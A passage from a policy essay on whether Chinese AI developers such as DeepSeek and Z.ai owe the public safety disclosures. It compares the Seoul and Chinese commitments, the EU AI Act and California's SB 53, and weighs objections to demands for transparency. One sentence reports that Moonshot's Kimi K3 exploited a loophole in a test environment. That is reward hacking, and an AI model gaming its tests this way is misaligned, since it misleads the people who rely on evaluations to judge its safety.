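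| Deadline for a framework | The next AI summit, in France in February 2025 | No framework promised |
| Exceptions | Information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, if the harm outweighs the benefit | None |
| Details they withhold from the public | They should share these with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate | Not covered |

The Chinese commitments require so little that a company hardly needs exceptions, though the lack of exceptions makes them look stricter. A company may tell the public about risks through a service agreement, so a paragraph warning that the chatbot makes mistakes might be enough. The commitments don't require a company to publish test results.

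The Seoul signatories promised more. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, assess whether a model has crossed them, and be open about how they do this. But a company may withhold anything that would raise risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and it is unclear whether that last phrase applies to both kinds of information or only to commercial secrets. If it applies only to secrets, a company could withhold anything that raised risk even slightly. Each company also decides for itself whether this exception applies.

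The Seoul text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered. Z.ai could therefore share the withheld details only with Beijing and claim to have kept this part of the promise, which is another reason the public part matters to foreigners. The signatories also agreed to assess risks before and during training where appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) examines what this commitment means when combined with the duty to share.

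Singer describes both sets of commitments as promising red-teaming to identify severe threats. The Seoul text mentions severe threats, but AGORA's translation of the Chinese text doesn't. The Chinese text calls for testing a model before every release or update, with an emphasis on reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. DeepSeek would have broken its promise by releasing V3.2 without any red-teaming, but probably not by omitting only tests related to biological weapons.

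The preamble gives critics a stronger argument. In it, the Chinese companies wrote that such commitments are key to earning the trust of the global community, and they accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders". It is therefore hard for them to tell a foreign critic that their safety work is purely a domestic matter.

### What the companies delivered

Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline, though the published record is slightly confusing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) credited the company with a published framework that it was still implementing. But the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the same month, gives a title and date for each of five American frameworks and none for Z.ai. By July 2026, the institute had concluded that Z.ai had no published framework. The entry crediting Z.ai with one may have come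 from the company's answer to a survey.

In July 2025, a network of Chinese AI safety institutions released a revised version of the Chinese commitments, in which companies also promised to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings and to share good practice internationally. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the commitments' new website listed five more signatories and summarised 43 common ways of carrying out the promises, but describes the summaries as fairly generic, with little detail on what any particular company did.

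It isn't clear whether DeepSeek endorsed the revision. Concordia AI describes the new signatories as joining the original seventeen, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. CAICT, which led the work, said it would promote the commitments through "disclosure actions" and test verification, according to a notice republished by Secrss (2025). More than a year later, SemiAnalysis found public safety results for very few Chinese models, so these actions haven't yet led to many published results.

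Under these promises, Z.ai owes the public a framework, and all seventeen companies owe the public some account of their safety measures and their models' risks. Moonshot is not among the seventeen or the original sixteen at Seoul, so critics need another argument for demanding anything from it.

### What European and Californian law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and its safety chapter applies only to these models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2025) explains that a company that follows that chapter must write a safety framework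 and a report on each model, and tell the authorities about serious incidents.

Most of this goes to the EU's AI Office, not the public. Under the code, companies should publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53 puts more weight on publication. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary covering their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do,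 they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 also uses private channels. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who have reasonable cause to disclose a safety risk, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025).

Neither law exempts Chinese companies. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that put a model on the European market, and under the European Commission's guidelines, that includes uploading it to a public repository. But V3.2 probably falls below both thresholds. It builds on DeepSeek's V3, which used 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual estimate of training computation is six times the product of those two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴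 calculations, which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. DeepSeek trained the model further to produce V3.2, but probably not enough to triple the total.

The Commission can designate a model below the European threshold as a systemic risk, and newer Chinese models may exceed the threshold anyway. The rules would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in Europe. The Commission's first list of the code's signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer, and Meta had refused to sign.

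Critics can use these laws to judge whether a demand is fair. Someone who wants DeepSeek to publish its complete test results is asking for more than either law requires of OpenAI. Asking for a summary of the company's tests and their results, with reasons for any redactions, would be much fairer.

### "Setting standards is the state's job"

Labenz regards Z.ai's lack of a framework as a real failure, but he tries to explain it from the Chinese companies' point of view. He guesses that they see safety standards as the government's business, so a company that published its own framework might seem to be overstepping. He also thinks they expect the official standards to become tougher and are prepared to meet them.

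The filing system makes this division of labour plausible. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* compares the system, which had registered 302 AI services by the end of that year, to a licensing regime. Leaving standards to the state also has some appeal. A company that writes its own framework decides how much danger other people should accept, and many critics of American developers would prefer public authorities to make that decision.

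But a company can let the state set the standard and still show that it has met it. A drug company doesn't decide how safe a medicine has to be, but it has to produce the trial results. Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments in its own name. If it later concluded that it shouldn't be the one to publish a framework, it could have explained this publicly, since the commitments require signatories to give reasons when their approach changes.

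The state's standards also have to cover the danger in question. China's filing process mostly doesn't test for the frontier risks that worry people abroad. The Future of Life Institute calls it "complete passivity" for a company building highly advanced AI to defer entirely to government guidance.

Chinese officials don't seem to object in general to publicity about companies' safety measures. A July 2026 digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree relays the internet regulator's account of a campaign against AI abuses. The regulator said MiniMax was detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, Zhipu had built a model to review content in several media, and DeepSeek had added anomaly checks to its training data collection. It gave no results for these measures. But if a regulator can announce that a company blocks malware requests, it could presumably let the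 company publish how often the block works.

### "Publication rewards presentation"

A good writer can make mediocre safety work look impressive. The Future of Life Institute found that even the more complete frameworks from leading American companies sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

Companies' record on earlier promises supports the same conclusion. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies' public behaviour against eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only 53%. Because the scores depend on what companies disclosed, some of OpenAI's lead may reflect better reporting. Wang and colleagues propose that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

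Even if this objection holds, publishing a safety promise also makes it easier to notice when a company weakens it. By comparing old documents with new ones, people have learned that American companies weakened their safety pledges. If DeepSeek had an internal rule against releasing a model above some level of biological risk and relaxed it last month, nobody outside the company would know.

### "Chinese models are behind"

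The Korea Times quoted Eric Xu of Huawei wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies debate. He was talking about the pace of development, not disclosure, but his remark suggests the argument that a company whose models can't do much harm doesn't owe the world a report on catastrophic risk.

It is reasonable to demand less from developers of smaller models. A small translation model, for example, should not need a bioweapons assessment. Western lawmakers have accepted this principle. Both the AI Act and SB 53 exempt developers from some safety requirements if their models were trained with less computing power.

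It is harder to say which Chinese models the principle excuses. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and Z.ai itself thought GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking to justify delaying the release of its weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has exploited a loophole in a test environment. A company can't know that its model is below a dangerous threshold unless it has tested the model or has a good argument from weaker evidence, and it could publish the test results or the argument in a page or two.

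Being behind the frontier is also less reassuring when a company releases weights, because it can't tighten the safeguards later. Huawei signed the Chinese commitments to red-team models before release and tell the public about their risks, and those commitments apply whether or not it is at the frontier. As the gap closes, being behind will become a weaker excuse for not being transparent.

### "Western companies fall short too"

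Western developers have often been late with their own model documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Xu's remark suggests much the same excuse. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish a model card until August.

Companies have also withdrawn promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned similar pledges, and the institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".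 Labenz compares this with Z.ai's missing framework but admits that the cases differ. Anthropic loosened a strict policy, while Z.ai never produced the policy it had promised.

OpenAI was also slow to tell Australia about the breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This was as much a failure of private disclosure as of publication, because OpenAI could have warned the government in confidence. If American companies are slow to inform even a friendly government, Chinese developers can reasonably ask why critics direct so many of their demands at China.

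The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined this kind of reply in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), an essay about who may condemn terrorism. A critic can lose the standing to condemn an act by doing the same thing or sharing responsibility for it, though the act may still be wrong. If OpenAI's managers criticized DeepSeek for hiding a safety problem, DeepSeek could point to OpenAI's own record, but this wouldn't answer the same complaint from the Kenyan farmer or from Hashim, a journalist with no models to test.

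The lapses described here don't show that the demand for transparency is too strict. Google produced a model card within weeks, and it could have waited for the card before making the model widely available. But if companies that believe in transparency keep missing their own deadlines, the deadlines may be unrealistic.

Competition makes the objection stronger. If a company loses customers or gives its rivals useful information by publishing, it is unfair to demand this of DeepSeek but not of OpenAI. The fair response is to apply the same rule to both. Z.ai can't use this argument to get out of its Seoul promise, however, because the signatories didn't make their commitments conditional on everyone else keeping theirs.

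### Publication or assurance

Most people who want to know that a model is safe would rather have someone they trust read the test results than read them themselves. Airline passengers, for example, rely on aviation authorities to review the manufacturer's test reports.

On March 11, 2019, the day after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, China's aviation regulator ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the plane. The American regulator, which had certified it, followed two days later. Chinese passengers didn't have to rely entirely on the manufacturer's home government, because their own regulator could ground the planes. No regulator can stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded, so foreigners would need a reviewer they trusted to examine an open-weight model before its release.

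The reasons for demanding transparency support publication and outside assurance to different degrees.

| Reason for the demand | Does it support publication? | Would a trusted reviewer be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers could learn from the work | Yes, for methods and incidents that are safe to share | Partly, if the reviewer may pass on the lessons |
| People at risk need someone to judge the danger for them | Mainly for a summary | Yes, if the reviewer answers to them and can object in time |
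| Nobody should depend entirely on a company's goodwill | Only if readers can act on what they learn | Yes, if the reviewer or a government can stop a release |
| The company promised to publish | Yes, for whatever it promised | No |
| Outsiders should be able to correct mistakes | Yes | Partly, because only the chosen reviewer can look |

If a trusted reviewer checked the imagined safe company's work, that would answer most of the moral complaint. The Kenyan farmer would no longer depend only on the company's good intentions, and the company wouldn't have to publish details that might help an attacker or a competitor. Some information would still have to be published, because a review can't reassure people who don't know it took place. They would need to know which model the review covered, what kinds of danger the reviewer looked for, whether the review finished before release and what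 it concluded.

DeepSeek has no such reviewer that people outside China know of and have reason to trust. It could look for one, or publish enough for strangers to judge its safety work themselves. If it does neither, it can't fairly call a demand for publication excessive, because it has given the people its models might harm no other way to judge that work.
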